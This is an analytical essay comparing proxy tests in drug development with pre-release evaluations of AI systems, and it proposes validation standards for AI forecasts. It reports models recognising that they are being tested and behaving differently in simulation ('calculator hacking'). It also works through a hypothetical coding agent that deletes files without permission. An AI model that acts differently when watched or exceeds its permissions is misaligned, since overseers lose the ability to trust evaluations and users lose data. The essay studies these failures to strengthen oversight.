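In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose a permanent organisation for such studies. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to have thousands of people use commercial AI systems remotely for realistic tasks. Participants would report how they used the answers, where they got confused and when they gave up. Automated scripts would run the same tasks without people, and FRAME would score both sets of results by the same rules.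 It would publish measures such as how often people had to redo work or relied too heavily on a system.

Running each task with the system alone and with users is the most useful part of the plan, because it would measure the gap between the two. Repeating the comparison for each new system would show whether that gap was shrinking. Schwartz and Waters call the variation in how people use AI "user entropy", and argue that tests should measure it instead of treating it as noise.

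FRAME's March 2026 paper is a proposal and reports no trial results. Its panels would also still be a proxy for real use. For risky subjects, participants would work on safer substitute tasks, and someone paid to imagine chest pain may describe it differently from someone who has it. The medical-advice study had the same limitation. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic conditions only after models succeed with invented scenarios.

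## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

The table compares the nine cases. Where a case includes several studies, it uses the one with the clearest check against a real outcome.

| Case | What was substituted | What stayed real | Real outcome used as the check | Number of outcomes | Who ran the test | Did the result transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver chip | The patient's liver and body | Drug, human liver cells | Known liver injury in patients | 27 drugs | Ewart and colleagues, mostly at the chip's maker | Mostly: flagged 17 of 22 toxic drugs, cleared 5 of 5 harmless ones |
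| Gut organoids in cystic fibrosis | The patient's lungs and other organs | Drug, patient's own gut cells | Change in lung function | 21 results | Berkers and colleagues, hospital researchers | Yes, loosely (correlation 0.61) |
| Tumour organoids (SENSOR) | The rest of the patient's body | Drug, patient's own tumour cells | Tumour shrinkage on scans | 6 patients | Ooft and colleagues, at a cancer hospital | No: none of the 6 responded |
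| COVID-19 drugs | The infected patient | Drug, the virus or its spike | Death or recovery in randomised trials | 3 drugs | Several laboratories, one with a stake in its drug | No for hydroxychloroquine, unproven for the other two |
| Deployment simulation | ChatGPT's software and new conversations | Model, earlier conversations | Graded failure rates after release | 20 rates for GPT-5.4 | Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI | Partly: some forecasts almost exact, one wrong by a factor of 21 |
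| Test recognition | Real users and their requests | Model | Signs of awareness in real conversations | 3 measures for GPT-5.2 | Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI | No: a detector labelled about 99% of test transcripts as tests, and 5% of real ones |
| Smart-home agents | The home's devices | Planned commands | What a camera recorded | 240 trials with lights | Zhan and colleagues, mostly at a university | Depends on timing: 42 failures at the set deadline, none once the lights settled |
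| Small stand-in models | The large model | Training text | Which text made the better large model | 300 pairs of text collections | Magnusson and colleagues, mostly at a non-profit institute | In about 80% of pairs |
| Medical advice | The person asking | Model, written scenario | Answers from people using the model | 1,800 responses | Bean and colleagues, led from a university | No: 95% named a relevant condition without people, under 35% with them |

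### Many runs, few separate cases

Much of the data in the AI cases is repetition, although these cases seem to have far more data than the drug-testing ones. Ewart and colleagues used 870 chips to test 27 drugs. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of one company's product. The 300 pairs of text collections come from 25 collections, so one unusual collection affects 24 pairs. Zhan and colleagues warn that repeated trials in one home are no substitute for trials in different homes.

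Suppose a forecasting method's error varies between releases with a standard deviation of σr, and chance variation in the sampled conversations adds σs. After *m* releases, the uncertainty in the method's average error is

√((σr² + σs²)/*m*)

If σr is 30%, σs is 10% and there have been four releases, the uncertainty is about 16 percentage points. Sampling a hundred times as many conversations would cut σs to 1%, but the uncertainty would still be 15 points. Four more releases would reduce it to 11.

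### Why results fail to transfer

A proxy can leave out most of a body and still work if the result doesn't depend on what is missing. Gut organoids contain no lung tissue, but their swelling tracks lung function because the same faulty channel causes disease in both tissues. Researchers drew the wrong conclusion about hydroxychloroquine because the monkey cells they tested it in lacked a single enzyme, which was enough to reverse the result. A list of what a proxy lacks is therefore not much use until someone finds out which missing parts affect the result.

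*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its AI customer-service agents in a simulation, where tools that would normally change a record return invented responses in the correct format. These tests caught agents whose tool calls failed and a server that lacked the software to read tool calls. But they leave out the bank's own systems, with their delays, stored records and side effects. For example, an agent might repeat a refund request when the real system is slow to answer. The simulation has no such delay, so the agent would pass but could later refund a customer twice. Nubank also evaluates its agents with real customers, which gives it a chance to catch such errors.

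Unrealistic exposure can also make a test misleading. The organoid experiment with soluble ACE2 gave the drug time to act before the virus infected the cells, which it never has in a patient. For an AI model, exposure means the mix of requests it receives. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts come from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so testing a model on them is a little like giving a liver chip 300 times a patient's dose.

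Toxicologists can interpret the high dose because doses lie on a single scale, which lets them compare the harmful dose with the patient's. Prompts have no such scale. A prompt that this year's model fails on may be easy for next year's, and nobody has a formula for converting a prompt's difficulty into a failure rate. Sampling ordinary conversations avoids this problem but misses rare failures.

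Some outcomes can't occur in the proxy. An infected organoid can't die of respiratory failure, and the swelling of gut cells can't show that a drug causes depression. In AI testing, even the outcome measured in real use may not be the harm people care about. OpenAI checked its forecasts for emotional reliance against the share of real replies that a grader flagged as encouraging dependence, which does not show whether any user became dependent.

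Drug researchers would call the flagged reply a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit or harm that matters. Sweat chloride is a surrogate for health in cystic fibrosis, and it correlated only weakly with lung function in the organoid study. Finding out whether a flagged reply is a better or worse surrogate would require following users over time.

### When the test setup is at fault

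Researchers can also mistake a fault in their setup for a property of the thing they are testing. Smabers, Wensink and colleagues (2024), in *Organoids as a biomarker for personalized treatment in metastatic colorectal cancer*, found such a fault in the liquid used for growing tumour organoids. Some laboratories add N-acetylcysteine, which interferes with platinum-based chemotherapy drugs such as oxaliplatin. The additive raised the organoids' median resistance score for oxaliplatin-based treatment by 24%. Untreated organoids grew just as well without it.

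Smabers and colleagues point out that earlier studies using the additive found no link between organoids' and patients' responses to oxaliplatin. The additive may well have contributed to this failure, but a higher median score doesn't explain it alone, because raising every organoid's score by the same amount would not change their ranking. To contribute, the additive would have had to protect some tumours more than others or lead researchers to use the wrong cut-off. *Cancer organoid applications to investigate chemotherapy resistance* also notes that a study with better results for oxaliplatin used a different gel and left out three other ingredients.

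The improved test still needs confirmation. After five changes to the method, organoid and patient responses to oxaliplatin-based treatment had a correlation of 0.60, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.88 because there were only 11 comparisons. The researchers also chose between methods partly by how well each matched the patients' responses, which tends to inflate the final correlation.

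Repeating a faulty test may only reproduce the fault. In a 2019 study by Ooft and colleagues, two researchers separately tested oxaliplatin on organoids. Their results correlated at 0.97, although the test did not predict patients' responses. The correlation was 0.95 for irinotecan, where the test did predict them. The two smart-home simulators also agreed with each other, but both missed the same slow lights.

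People can similarly mistake why an AI agent fails. Two agents that Zhan and colleagues built took the planned actions in only 52 to 88% of simulated trials. One used ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. When the researchers kept that design but switched to another model on another company's servers, every action matched the plan. The design alone therefore doesn't explain the failures, though a reader could easily have blamed it. The researchers can't tell whether the model or the servers made the difference.

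Bürger, Besouw and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, distinguish a tool's reliability from the soundness of the study that tests it, and point out that only a sound study can show that a tool is reliable. OpenAI's calculator-hacking forecast shows why the distinction matters, because its reassuringly low rate came mainly from the simulation.

### Developers who test their own tools

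Emulate tested its own chip, and OpenAI tested its own forecasting method on its own models. Researchers at HUB Organoids, an organoid company, contributed to the 2024 study of growth liquids. It makes sense for developers to run these tests because they have the equipment, know how to use it, and may lose money if they rely on a bad test. But they also make many small decisions that can favour their product.

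Ewart and colleagues criticise studies in which researchers choose a model's important features after the fact instead of having independent experts choose them in advance. They used an outside consortium's criteria for this reason, but then picked the cut-off of 375 from their own results. They also chose the best cut-off for the competing spheroid test, which raised its sensitivity only to 47%. Their estimate that chips could earn the industry more than $24 billion a year is less careful, because they assumed that four chips for other kinds of toxicity would be as sensitive as the liver chip.

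An outsider can check the liver chip's score because the drugs' effects on patients are public and Ewart and colleagues published the results for each drug. Anyone who thinks levofloxacin belongs among the harmless drugs, for example, can recalculate the sensitivity. OpenAI, by contrast, controls the model, the simulation, the grader and the private conversations that provide the outcomes, and it also decides whether to release the model.

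The incentives also differ, because a chip maker wants its test to look accurate, while an AI developer also wants its model to pass. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low in most categories of prohibited content, an error that favours release. Nothing suggests this was deliberate, and OpenAI published corrections that made its method look worse. Still, a company has less commercial reason to look for errors that help its product.

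The nine cases can't show how much self-testing affects results, because they differ in so many other ways. Zhan and colleagues were more independent because other groups had built the simulators, but they were also promoting their own auditing method.

### Published arguments about the drug comparison

Bürger and colleagues report on a February 2025 workshop where 29 researchers discussed how to make medical AI trustworthy. The participants often compared AI with drugs, which start in the laboratory, go through staged trials and remain under surveillance after approval. They argued that medical AI should go through a similar process.

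The argument is most persuasive about what to measure. A model that makes accurate predictions may not change any doctor's decision, and a changed decision may not help the patient. Drug trials directly measure whether patients do better. The medical-advice study shows how much this can matter, since the models could answer correctly but their users often didn't benefit.

Bürger and colleagues argue that researchers can establish that an AI model works without knowing exactly how, as they can with a drug. They are more concerned that an AI system changes when its developer updates or retrains it, when its data shift and when clinics adapt to it, whereas a drug has a stable composition. They recommend using the comparison with drugs as a rough guide.

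This is informed opinion from invited participants, and it concerns medical AI. A hospital can compare the health of patients treated with and without a tool, but no single outcome would show whether a general chatbot works, because it helps people with everything from recipes to tax returns.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell raised broader doubts about whether governments could license advanced AI models as they license drugs. They argue that the product is hard to define, that some harms are too uncertain to be given reliable probabilities, and that risks may spread from one person or system to others. A precise context of use would help define the product, because it specifies the model, tools and users that a test result covers, but it would help much less with harms that nobody knows how to estimate.

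### Where AI researchers have an advantage

AI developers can test the exact model that people will use, whereas drug developers can't try a compound on future patients before human trials begin. AI developers can also copy the model, restore it to an earlier state and change one thing at a time. A patient can't be restored this way, so the CHOICES trial in cystic fibrosis needed a long break between drug and placebo. OpenAI could rerun GPT-5.4 on a different set of conversations without such a break.

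AI tests are also fast. Nubank can run 100 simulated customer-service sessions in under ten minutes, while running Emulate's 870 chips took 20 weeks, about six a day. This speed lets researchers repeat a test under many conditions. It also makes it easy to keep adjusting the test until it fits the cases at hand, so they need new cases to check the final version.

Real outcomes can also arrive quickly. OpenAI compared its GPT-5.4 forecasts with real conversations less than seven weeks after registering the first version. By contrast, the Dutch study behind *Patient-Derived Organoids Predict Treatment Response in Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* involved 232 patients but had only 42 organoids to compare with patients' responses, according to *Global research trends and hotspots of colorectal cancer organoids*.

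Developers get fast feedback only on failures that show up in the conversation. If someone follows an AI system's bad medical advice and becomes ill a month later, the developer may never find out.

### Where a model is unlike a drug

Drug companies also use their tests on something new each time, which weakens the objection that AI models keep changing. The companies rely on a test's record with earlier compounds, rather than assuming that a new compound is safe because the last one was. An AI developer can likewise rely on a test's record with earlier models.

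The human body stays much the same as drugs change, whereas an AI model and its surroundings change together. Tumours and viruses do evolve, but a healthy liver handles a drug in 2026 much as it did in 2016. Williams and colleagues list world events, the time of year and new outside tools among the things that can shift what people ask an AI. Changes in privacy rules can also alter which conversations are available for a simulation. A forecasting method with a good record on text conversations may therefore do badly once the same product can book flights.

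Models can also recognise tests, which makes a reference set less useful. A list of toxic drugs stays useful after publication because publishing it doesn't change how the drugs act, but a published AI test may end up in a later model's training data. Keeping tests private would prevent this, but a model could still recognise that a task is artificial. GPT-5.2's detector identified private tests about as reliably as public ones.

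The hardest problem is failures with no precedent. Williams and colleagues knew of only one significant new failure, calculator hacking, in the three releases after GPT-5. If each release had the same independent chance of bringing a new failure, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 1% to 91%. More conversations with those three models would not narrow the interval, because each release counts as one observation.

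Medicine has unprecedented failures too, such as the deaths in a trial of fialuridine. But only 15 people took the drug in that trial, whereas a new version of a popular chatbot can reach millions. Developers can release a model gradually, which limits the damage from failures that appear early and are easy to notice. Gradual release offers little protection if a single use could cause a disaster.

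Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but people may come to harm while governments wait for conclusive evidence. Drug regulators usually make companies wait for trial results. This is sensible when a trial is likely to reveal the harm, but a delay achieves much less if nobody knows what to look for.

### Track records and shared biology

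Researchers have two reasons to trust a liver chip's result for a new drug. The chip has a track record on earlier drugs, and its cells contain many of the enzymes that process drugs in a patient's liver.

A track record doesn't depend on biology, so the methods for scoring one also apply to AI. Zhan and colleagues compared several ways to predict which simulated passes would fail in a real home. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, where lower is better. Trusting the simulator, by assuming each pass had a 1% risk of failure, scored 0.317 in their later sessions. A simple table of each device's past delays scored 0.034. These results come from one home on one day, but they show that past outcomes can predict failures much better than the simulator's results can.

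Engineers have used similar methods without borrowing from medicine. Zhan and colleagues cite the principle that a simulation is valid only for a stated purpose, which closely resembles the FDA's concept of "context of use". They also cite research that compared self-driving cars' failures in simulation with their failures on a test track.

Shared biology lets researchers draw conclusions beyond the cases where a proxy's results have been checked against patients, as the FDA did when it extended ivacaftor's approval to further mutations. AI researchers rarely understand a model's behaviour well enough to make that kind of inference. A model in a sandbox can be an exact copy of the deployed one, which is a closer match than any organoid is to a patient, but calculator hacking showed that even an exact copy can behave differently in a simulation. Small stand-in models match the deployed model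 less closely, even when they are trained on the same text as the large ones.

Shared biology can also mislead. In SENSOR, using patients' own tumour cells gave the researchers reason to expect success, but they needed the trial to find out that the drugs didn't work.

AI developers usually lack such a reason, so they depend more on past outcomes. They can collect those outcomes quickly for common failures. If a failure has never happened, a test can show that it is possible, but passing the test is weak evidence that it won't happen.

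## What standards of validation AI proxy tests would need

Drug regulators already have rules for deciding when a laboratory test can replace or supplement an animal test. Many of their requirements have little to do with biology, so AI developers could borrow them.

### Rules for non-animal drug tests

The FDA's March 2026 draft guidance sets out four principles for validating "new approach methodologies", a term that covers organoids, chips and computer models.

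- Context of use: developers state which decision the result will inform.
- Human biological relevance: they show that the test reproduces the biology behind the harm. A liver test, for example, should contain the right types of cell and make albumin.
- Technical characterisation: they report sensitivity and specificity, justify their reference drugs, and give their criteria for calling a result positive, negative or inconclusive. They also show that results stay stable when new batches of cells arrive.
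- Fitness for purpose: they show that the test helps the agency make a decision. If an established method exists, the new one should characterise the risk at least as well.

Developers can validate a test, but only a regulator can qualify it. Emulate is seeking FDA qualification for its liver chip, which would save drug companies from arguing the general case for the chip in every drug application. The FDA still expects validation data for a qualified tool.

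The FDA will also consider results from an unvalidated test, along with the other evidence about the drug. Such a test can therefore provide a useful warning before anyone has shown that its passing results are reliable.

Toxicologists have traditionally validated new tests through ring trials, in which several laboratories run the same protocol on the same chemicals, and by comparing the results with those of animal tests. In 2024, the US Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM) proposed a more flexible approach. According to *Integrating New Approach Methodologies (NAMs) into Preclinical Regulatory Evaluation of Oncology Drugs*, 17 federal agencies backed criteria that depend on the context of use. *Reproduction of the human relevant potency threshold (HRPT) for estrogen receptor alpha* (Ryman and Becker, 2025) lists data integrity, transparency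 and independent review among the approach's elements, along with close equivalents of the FDA's first three principles.

van der Zalm and colleagues, whose framework strongly influenced ICCVAM's, argue that ring trials are slow and may measure a laboratory's skill instead of the test's quality. They suggest that one laboratory could repeat the test thoroughly and a second could then try it on a few coded chemicals. They also object to treating animal results as the truth. For skin allergies, combinations of non-animal tests correctly classified 76 to 85% of chemicals with known effects in people, compared with 74% for the standard mouse test. Had toxicologists scored the new tests against the mouse, they would have marked them down wherever the mouse was wrong.

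There is still a case for ring trials. Ryman and Becker, of the industry body the American Chemistry Council, acknowledge concern that abandoning the trials could cause a reproducibility crisis. Past trials have exposed ambiguous instructions and regional differences in laboratory plastics.

On 21 September 2026, the FDA (2026) replaced terms such as "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". The rule clarifies that companies may use other methods, but it does not change the evidentiary standards. A company that uses an organoid test must still show that the results can support the decision they are used for.

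### Translating the principles for AI

For an AI test, the context of use is a decision about a particular deployment, with named tools, permissions and users, and a limit on how often a defined failure may happen.

For AI proxy tests, the equivalent of biological relevance is a reason to believe that the test contains whatever causes the failure in real use. Developers can check this by removing a suspected cause and seeing whether the failure stops. Virologists ran a similar check by adding one enzyme to monkey cells, and found that hydroxychloroquine stopped working.

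Technical characterisation would mainly mean checking that the test is repeatable. Another team following the written instructions should get similar results, and so should another grader. Two AI graders may miss the same errors, so people should also check a sample of their decisions. If a record is missing, testers should abstain, as the smart-home researchers did, instead of counting a pass.

An AI test is fit for purpose if developers make better decisions with it than without it. To check this, developers should finalize their forecasts before anyone sees the outcomes, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, and compare them with a simple baseline, such as the old model's failure rate. The baseline corresponds to the FDA's established method. OpenAI's forecasts did not clearly beat this baseline.

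ICCVAM's emphasis on transparency and independent review suggests two further requirements. Developers would publish their false clearances along with the total number of passes, so that anyone could calculate how often a pass was wrong. Reviewers with no stake in the system's release would check the underlying data.

A validation should also expire when the model or its use changes. In *Next generation validation for next generation risk assessment*, Kopańska and Hartung (2026) propose that toxicologists judge each method against criteria set in advance, track versions, and agree on what will trigger a new review. They apply this to AI-based toxicology methods too, because these can drift as models, code or data change.

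AI systems are updated so often that no test of them would stay valid for long if every update voided its validation. *A Biology-Driven Framework for Selecting, Engineering, and Validating Physiologically Relevant Multicellular Tumour* suggests considering revalidation of a tumour model when a change affects the function the model is qualified for or the boundary between decisions. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could correct a spelling mistake in an agent's instructions without revalidating the test, but would have to revalidate it before giving the agent access to bank accounts.

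### A worked example: a coding agent that deletes files

Suppose a company plans to release a new version of its coding agent and worries that the agent will delete files without permission. The company first writes down that it will release the agent to existing business customers if it expects fewer than 30 unauthorised deletions per 100,000 sessions. Customers can let the agent edit code and run commands, but not touch live databases.

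The company then studies deletions by the previous version. Many happened after a full disk or a permission error, when the agent cleared space or started over. The company builds a simulated environment that produces these errors and confirms that deletions become rarer when it removes them.

To estimate the test's sensitivity, the company needs known failures that it did not use to build the environment. If the true sensitivity is *s* and the company wants a margin of error of *d*, the number it needs is about

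*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*d*²

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of ten percentage points, *n* is 61.5, so the company needs 62 failures. A margin of five points would require about 246. The previous version made 22 unauthorised deletions per 100,000 sessions, so the company would have to monitor about 280,000 sessions and catch every deletion to collect 62.

The failures also have to be reasonably independent. If they came in groups of four that each shared a cause, and the test's results within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the company would need about 155 failures for the same precision.

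The company runs each of the 62 cases 20 times with the version of the agent that failed, because an agent doesn't always repeat its mistakes. A failure counts as detected if it recurs at least once. The test detects 50 of the 62 failures, a sensitivity of 81% (95% confidence interval 69% to 89%). The company also reruns sessions that ended harmlessly, to see whether the environment causes deletions that didn't happen in real use. A second team rebuilds the environment from the written instructions, uses a different grader and gets similar results.

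The company then tests the new version on 200,000 simulated sessions, based on a random sample of recent use. The agent makes 24 unauthorised deletions, or 12 per 100,000 sessions. Because the test misses about a fifth of known failures, the company raises its forecast to 15 per 100,000. Using the unfavourable ends of both confidence intervals raises it to 26, which is still under the limit. The correction for missed failures assumes that the new version's failures are no harder to reproduce than the old version's.

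Before releasing the agent, the company gives an outside reviewer its forecast of 15 unauthorised deletions in the first 100,000 sessions, along with the baseline forecast of 22. The agent makes 45, so the test falsely cleared it. The baseline would also have cleared it, but was too low by a factor of about two, compared with three for the company's forecast.

The company publishes the result, restricts the agent's permissions and looks for the cause. Perhaps the new version works for hours at a time and runs into errors that the shorter simulated sessions never produced. The company can add the 45 deletions to the reference set, but it can't assume that the repaired test works until it has made a new forecast and checked it. If it later gives the agent access to live databases, it will need to validate the test for that use too.

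### More tests or better tests

Simulating two million sessions would not have corrected the company's forecast, because the environment lacked something that mattered. Scannell and Bosley (2016) make a similar argument about drug discovery in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though researchers became able to make and screen compounds far faster.

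Their answer centres on predictive validity, which they measure as the correlation ρ between a compound's test score *Y* and its eventual result in people, *R*. A company pursues compounds that score above a threshold *y*, and a compound succeeds if its result is above a threshold *r*. The share of pursued compounds that succeed is

P(*R* ≥ *r* and *Y* ≥ *y*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*)

Suppose both scores follow a bell curve, 1% of compounds would succeed, and the company pursues the best-scoring one in every 1,000. If the correlation between the scores is 0.4, about 14% of the compounds it pursues will succeed. If it screens ten times as many and pursues the best one in 10,000, the share rises to 21%. If it still screens 1,000 but the correlation is 0.5, the share is 23%. Scannell and Bosley find that, in some conditions, a 0.1 increase in correlation can offset a 100-fold difference in screening volume.

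Adding more weak tests may not help much either. In one of their calculations, the company had to screen 14 compounds for each good one it found when it used a single test with a correlation of 0.9, and 70 when it used three successive tests with correlations of 0.6.

Scannell and Bosley's mathematics is sound, but they present their explanation of rising costs as a hypothesis. Their model describes a search for rare successes among many candidates, so it applies more directly to an AI developer choosing among hundreds of training methods or safeguards than to one deciding whether to release a single model.

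Small improvements in predictive validity are hard to detect. Researchers would need roughly 1,000 known outcomes for each test to reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.4 from one of 0.5. Scannell and Bosley accept that nobody can measure predictive validity precisely in drug discovery, and recommend comparing tests on standard collections of drugs. AI developers could build similar collections of past failures.

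### What AI bodies ask for now

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In August, it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for designing assessments of an AI system's real-world impact.

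*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the January draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group formed by nine countries and the European Union. The paper advises evaluators to define their purpose before testing, make conditions resemble real use where practical, and check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample.

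This is good advice, but the group limited its scope mainly to tests of what models can do. It left out tests of AI agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. The coding-agent forecast would fall outside its scope for all three reasons. For agents, the group refers evaluators to other work, including an example protocol from METR.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The International Network points out that the code requires tests to demonstrate external validity, meaning that their results hold in real-world conditions. Companies that sign must also use methods that minimise deception by the model and match its expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). *Overview of the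 Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that these companies report on safety before release and update the report as risks change.

| Proposed requirement | Closest existing standard |
|---|---|
| Stated decision and deployment | International Network: a purpose defined before testing. EU code: tests that match expected use |
| A reason the test shares the relevant causes | EU code: external validity |
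| Repeatability across laboratories and graders | EU code: reproducibility. International Network: automated grading checked against people |
| Forecasts frozen before outcomes | No clear equivalent |
| A simple baseline to beat | International Network: comparison with human or AI performance, but not with a simple forecast |
| Published false clearances | No clear equivalent |
| Independent review | EU code: external evaluators, with exemptions |
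| Expiry when the model or its use changes | EU code: safety reports updated as risks change |

No AI body appears to require developers to compare their forecasts with what happened after release, and this is the largest gap. Companies that sign the EU code commit to estimating how likely each major risk is, but those estimates can't establish a track record unless someone checks them against outcomes. AI also seems to have no counterpart to qualification, in which a public body finds that a particular test can support a particular kind of release decision.

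The exemptions from outside evaluation are another weakness. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lets a company skip this evaluation if no qualified evaluator is available or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Companies establish similarity partly through benchmark scores, so one proxy result can excuse a model from further scrutiny. This could let problems go unnoticed, as with warm-sounding models that matched their counterparts on benchmarks but made more errors.

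### Cost, speed and secrecy

Validation can be slow and expensive. *Transitional initiatives for advancing the phasing out of the use of animals* reports that non-animal tests for skin irritation took five to seven years each to validate. It also cites an estimate that a single validation costs at least €200,000 to €500,000, possibly excluding staff costs. AI developers, by contrast, may replace a model within months.

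A developer would validate a testing method and then use it on many models, which weakens this objection. Freezing a forecast before release takes very little time, and scoring it afterward delays nothing. Independent teams could repeat the method between releases. Tests with human participants will remain expensive, though, and a small company may never see 62 independent failures of one kind. Several companies could pool their cases if their products are similar enough.

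Developers don't need to meet every requirement for every test. The FDA's willingness to consider unvalidated methods suggests that the requirements could reasonably depend on how a result is used. A developer can investigate any worrying result, whatever the test's track record, but should meet every requirement before using a pass to justify a release or weaker safeguards.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because users' conversations are private and companies may not want competitors to see their failure rates. An outside reviewer could examine records inside the company and publish only the number of passes and false clearances and the size of the forecast errors. If the details of a failure would help attackers, the company could withhold them until it has fixed the problem.

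A company can also keep a forecast secret until release and still prove that it hasn't changed it. Before release, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the forecast that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the text. After release, it reveals the forecast, and anyone can recalculate the code to check that it matches. But a company could register ten forecasts and reveal only the best, so the reviewer needs a complete list of them. The reviewer also has to check a sample of real sessions, because the code can't be used to check whether the company counted its failures honestly.

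### Catastrophic failures

Some failures are so harmful that nobody could wait for 62 examples. Developers also can't show that such failures are rare enough simply by running more tests, because ruling out a rate above one in 100 million with 95% confidence would take about 300 million independent trials without a failure. Every trial would also have to represent real use.

Toxicologists face a milder version of this problem when they study a harm for which few reference chemicals exist. van der Zalm and colleagues recommend concentrating on positive and negative controls, substances that reliably do or do not trigger the test. An AI developer can use a model with a planted fault as a positive control. A test that misses the planted fault is inadequate, but one that finds it may still miss faults that arise naturally.

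Understanding the causes can sometimes replace a track record, as it did when the FDA approved ivacaftor for additional mutations. The nearest AI equivalent is evidence that a model lacks an ability it would need to cause the harm. A model that can't find software flaws can't use new ones to break into a power station, however badly it behaves. But testers must be sure they have drawn out the model's best performance, and the argument no longer holds once models acquire the ability.

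Proxy tests alone can't give a developer strong assurance about a model that has the ability. The developer can limit the model's access, require human approval for certain actions, or decide not to release it. Tests can help find weaknesses in these precautions, but they can't provide a reliable estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

### Staged release and monitoring

A staged release, which starts with a small share of users, provides data on real outcomes while limiting the damage. If the coding-agent company had stopped to check after 100,000 sessions, it would have discovered its false clearance after 45 deletions. A full release, at ten million sessions a month, would have caused about 4,500 deletions in the first month.

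The first stage needs enough sessions to distinguish the true deletion rate from the limit. Ten thousand would have been too few, because the company would have expected four or five deletions and the limit allows three. Rarer failures need far more sessions.

Early users can also differ from later ones. Enthusiasts who volunteer for a trial may watch an agent closely and stop it before it does harm, while later users may leave it running overnight. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing the first users at random. They should also count actions that a person or a filter blocked, because otherwise good safeguards make the model itself look safer than it is.

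Monitoring also keeps a validation up to date. *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* recommends that laboratories keep sharing problems and reproducibility results after a method enters regulatory use. AI developers could likewise share the failures their tests missed, so that others can add them to their reference sets.

Monitoring helps much less once people have downloaded a model, because its developer can't recall the copies and may never learn how people use them. Tests before release therefore matter more for downloadable models, even though their developers will have fewer real outcomes to check those tests against.
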